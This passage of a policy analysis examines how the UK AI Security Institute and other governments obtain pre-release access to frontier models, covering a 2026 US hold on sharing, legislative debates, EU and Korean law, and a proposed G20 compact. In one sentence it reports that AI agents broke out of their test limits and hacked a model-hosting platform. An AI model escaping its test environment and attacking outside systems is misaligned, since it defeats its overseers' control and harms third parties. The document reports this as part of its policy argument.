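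Adan and colleagues suggest more immediate changes. Each participant in a joint test should get direct access to the models and computing power, lead the work on at least one type of harm, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. Access should come with written terms lasting several years. For open-weight models, the members could arrange most of this among themselves if someone paid for the computing power. For an unreleased closed model, they would also need the developer's consent, since an institute whose access the developer grants voluntarily cannot simply pass it on to nine others. A company could also weaken a joint demand by offering one member better terms than the rest.

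So far the record fits Leicht's positive advice better than the hope that members would gain influence by acting together. The joint tests have produced knowledge that governments can use at home, such as how badly agents handle fraud and which languages automatic graders misjudge. Members have largely not tried pooling their work to influence developers, since no published exercise is known to have included an unreleased model.

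The French institute's 2026 paper on limited resources recommends that, before testing anything, evaluators establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. This is sensible advice for a small state like Kenya, which cannot decide when an American company releases a model but can decide whether its own ministries should trust an agent with citizens' data.

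## The American hold on British testing in 2026 and the case for legal powers

In 2026 the US government asked two developers not to share new models with Britain until American officials had tested them. A developer may also refuse to share an unreleased model for reasons of its own.

### From export limits to a request about Britain

In June the US had already imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners for its Mythos cybersecurity model itself, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme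 called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explained that both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to UK AISI for testing, although it had given similar American organisations access. Kelly calls Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model to launch without a British pre-release test. That seems to overlook Claude 3 in 2024, but the lack of a test was a clear break with recent practice.

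The news raised fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Critics also complained that the Trump administration had disclosed little of its own AI security framework. Britain might therefore have to rely on American reviews that it could not inspect.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "this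 has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The American hold makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws threatens anyone who has not yet fixed them, and the US wanted to fix its own first. But a British government laboratory is an unlikely source of attacks on American networks, even after its testing accident in July, and the laboratory could have found flaws that American testers missed.

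Stan describes a request, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order. The difference may not have mattered much to companies that needed the same government's approval for their partner lists. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible".

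It is less clear which other models the hold affected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) presents this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Butcher attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and writes that it also covered Google DeepMind.

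The hold is often said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. But Mythos 5.1 had launched without a British test 40 days before the reversal became public. Butcher writes that Anthropic restricted that model because of the White House's instruction. If so, the policy must have existed before September. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" makes this plausible.

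The reversal is good evidence that Britain can influence the American government, at least as a close ally making a narrow request. It is weaker evidence that Britain can rely on testing the models, because developers regained permission to share them but could still decline, and the administration could change its mind again.

The hold also mattered more for models that had no public version. When a model is on general sale, UK AISI can test the public version from launch day, so under a hold it loses only its head start and perhaps the chance to test with the filters off. Mythos 5.1 had no public version, so Britain had no obvious way to examine it.

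### Can voluntary access replace regulation?

Since December 2023, British ministers have used voluntary testing as a reason to postpone legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised this approach in 2024. It argued that the AI Safety Institute needed legal backing to obtain models and information from companies, and that tests could do little to protect the public unless someone had the power to act on the results.

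Parliament took up much the same argument in 2026, after OpenAI agents broke out of their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had explained the Bletchley testing deal to MPs in 2023, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder.

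The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest case for legislation. The MPs praised UK AISI's work but warned that a company cooperating voluntarily can still withhold an unreleased model, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when it disagrees with the government about a model's safety. The last of these matters most for influence over a release, because the company can still launch a model that British testers think is too dangerous.

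The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework. Two of them are that Britain has no statutory power to obtain a model and no power to restrict or halt its deployment. These correspond closely to what voluntary access leaves out. A country could adopt either power without the other. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

Other gaps concern what happens before launch, including controls on how companies train models and use them internally. The committee also acknowledged that most of the leading developers are outside the UK's "jurisdictional reach".

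The main argument for keeping UK AISI's testing voluntary is that companies trust the institute. Developers switch off their filters for British testers and let them attack internal monitoring systems. They might be less forthcoming if those testers could fine them or block a launch. Lawyers would vet each disclosure, and the testers might get only what the statute required.

UK AISI does not appear to want such powers. On 12 October it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", but wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards and best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. Narayan was due to warn in a London speech the same day that frontier labs could not be left to regulate themselves, so the government had apparently not ruled out either voluntary standards or legal requirements.

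The trust argument is reasonable, but it mainly counts against making the testers the regulator, and a government could keep the two roles separate. Britain's air accident investigators can legally demand evidence but do not assign blame, while a separate authority regulates the airlines. A similar law for AI could give UK AISI a right to test models and leave penalties to another body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sees many merits in Britain's reliance on existing regulators, but accepts that many of them lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI.

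September's hold also weakens the trust argument, because Anthropic had worked with the institute for years and Britain still did not get Mythos 5.1. But the hold does not clearly support legislation either, because Parliament cannot give orders to the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies.

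### Britain's unwritten bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In March 2025, the Labour minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament whether the institute should have regulatory powers. She replied that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate for the most powerful AI systems, according to the answer published by Parallel Parliament.

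By July the emphasis had changed. When asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". This makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it does not help a government examine a general-purpose model before anyone uses it. Starmer left office in July 2026 without passing a frontier AI law.

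Andy Burnham's government has not revived the plan. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but at the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan justified this by arguing that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

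Breese also cites John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on licensed material, and copyright owners mostly enforce their rights through civil suits. A more basic problem is that Britain is mostly worried about models trained elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim in its case against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. Copyright law may discourage companies from building frontier models in Britain, but this gives Britain no hold over models built abroad.

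The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers in Britain to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This could reduce the damage from a dangerous model without its developer's cooperation, and Leicht recommends a similar approach for countries outside the US and China. But the bill would not give UK AISI access to any models.

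### What the EU and South Korea can demand

Among the Network's members without a frontier industry comparable to America's, the European Union has gone furthest in regulating developers by law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

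The Act lets the Commission demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access through the developer's software interface or to source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

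On paper this covers all three degrees of influence, and it is much more than UK AISI can do. But the Act does not require a developer to get the AI Office's approval before launch, and most of its obligations begin when a model reaches the market. So Britain, with no legal power, could sometimes see a model earlier than the AI Office does. The enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use them against large American companies.

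South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks and report the results to the government. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative whom officials can contact. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. That amount is negligible for a frontier developer, whose main reasons to comply are probably its reputation and its wish to keep doing business in Korea.

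### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company plans to launch a model in three weeks, and the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. A mid-sized country with a competent institute wants to test it.

Under voluntary access, the company lends the institute the model for two weeks at the institute's request. The testers find a jailbreak, and the company fixes it because the testing was useful and free. They also find that the model can take over a simulated hospital network, a problem that can't be fixed quickly. They recommend delaying the launch by a month, but the company declines and launches on time. The country has learned about the danger, improved a safeguard, and had a couple of weeks to warn its hospitals.

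Now suppose the country bans the sale of such a model until a regulator has tested it and accepted the result. This is stricter than the EU's law. The company can no longer ignore the testers, who can take the several weeks a thorough test needs. If they want a stronger safeguard, the company must provide it or give up its sales there.

The value of this power depends largely on the size of the market. A company might delay a global launch for the EU, with about 450 million people, but if a small country held it up, it would probably launch everywhere else first. Local customers would then have to wait for the model, while criminals abroad could use it against them from the first day. If the company published the model's weights, a sales ban would do very little, because people could download them from another country. The law would also not apply to a model the company used only inside its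 own laboratories.

In the last case, the country has the same law, but the US government forbids the company to share the model with foreign testers. The company will almost certainly obey the US government. The country can still keep the product out, but it learns nothing about the model. Its banks and software firms will soon complain that foreign competitors have better tools, including tools for defending their networks. Ministers could let the model in based on American test results, but then the US would in effect be deciding for them.

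The law would still have some value here because it would create pressure that voluntary access does not. A company that is losing sales has a reason to lobby its own government for permission to share, and that reason could be quite strong if the market is large.

Even a law about market entry would probably not have helped Britain with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to a set of American organisations, so there were no British sales to block. The same is true of the June restrictions, under which Washington kept foreign users out. Such a law is weakest when the developer's home government does not want a model to leave the country, which is most likely with the most dangerous models.

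### The November letter and the G20

Only the American government can lift an American restriction, so Britain also needs an agreement with Washington. Burnham now wants an international agreement, and UK AISI has supplied much of the argument for it. In a letter dated 29 November, its directors warned the prime minister that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were highly uncertain, but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

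*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is a good example of how an institute can matter without any power over companies. Burnham had the letter published on 30 November, quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day, and put the technical judgment in it at the centre of national policy. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

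The letter also shows a limit of pre-deployment testing. If the danger arises while a company is using a model to build the next one, a test shortly before public release comes too late. Neither UK AISI's usual arrangement nor a market-entry law deals with this well.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The independent checks are the closest to what UK AISI does now. The announcement offers companies the institute's help with evaluation but does not require them to accept it. It also does not mention a right for governments to test foreign models or stop a release.

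According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He has not committed to a British law in the meantime. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws."

Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that a compact would also need the US and China to join. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, though his position seems to be softening. The most useful clause for Britain might be a modest promise by governments not to stop their companies from sharing models with allied testers. Washington has already conceded this once, in October. UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting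 in Miami.
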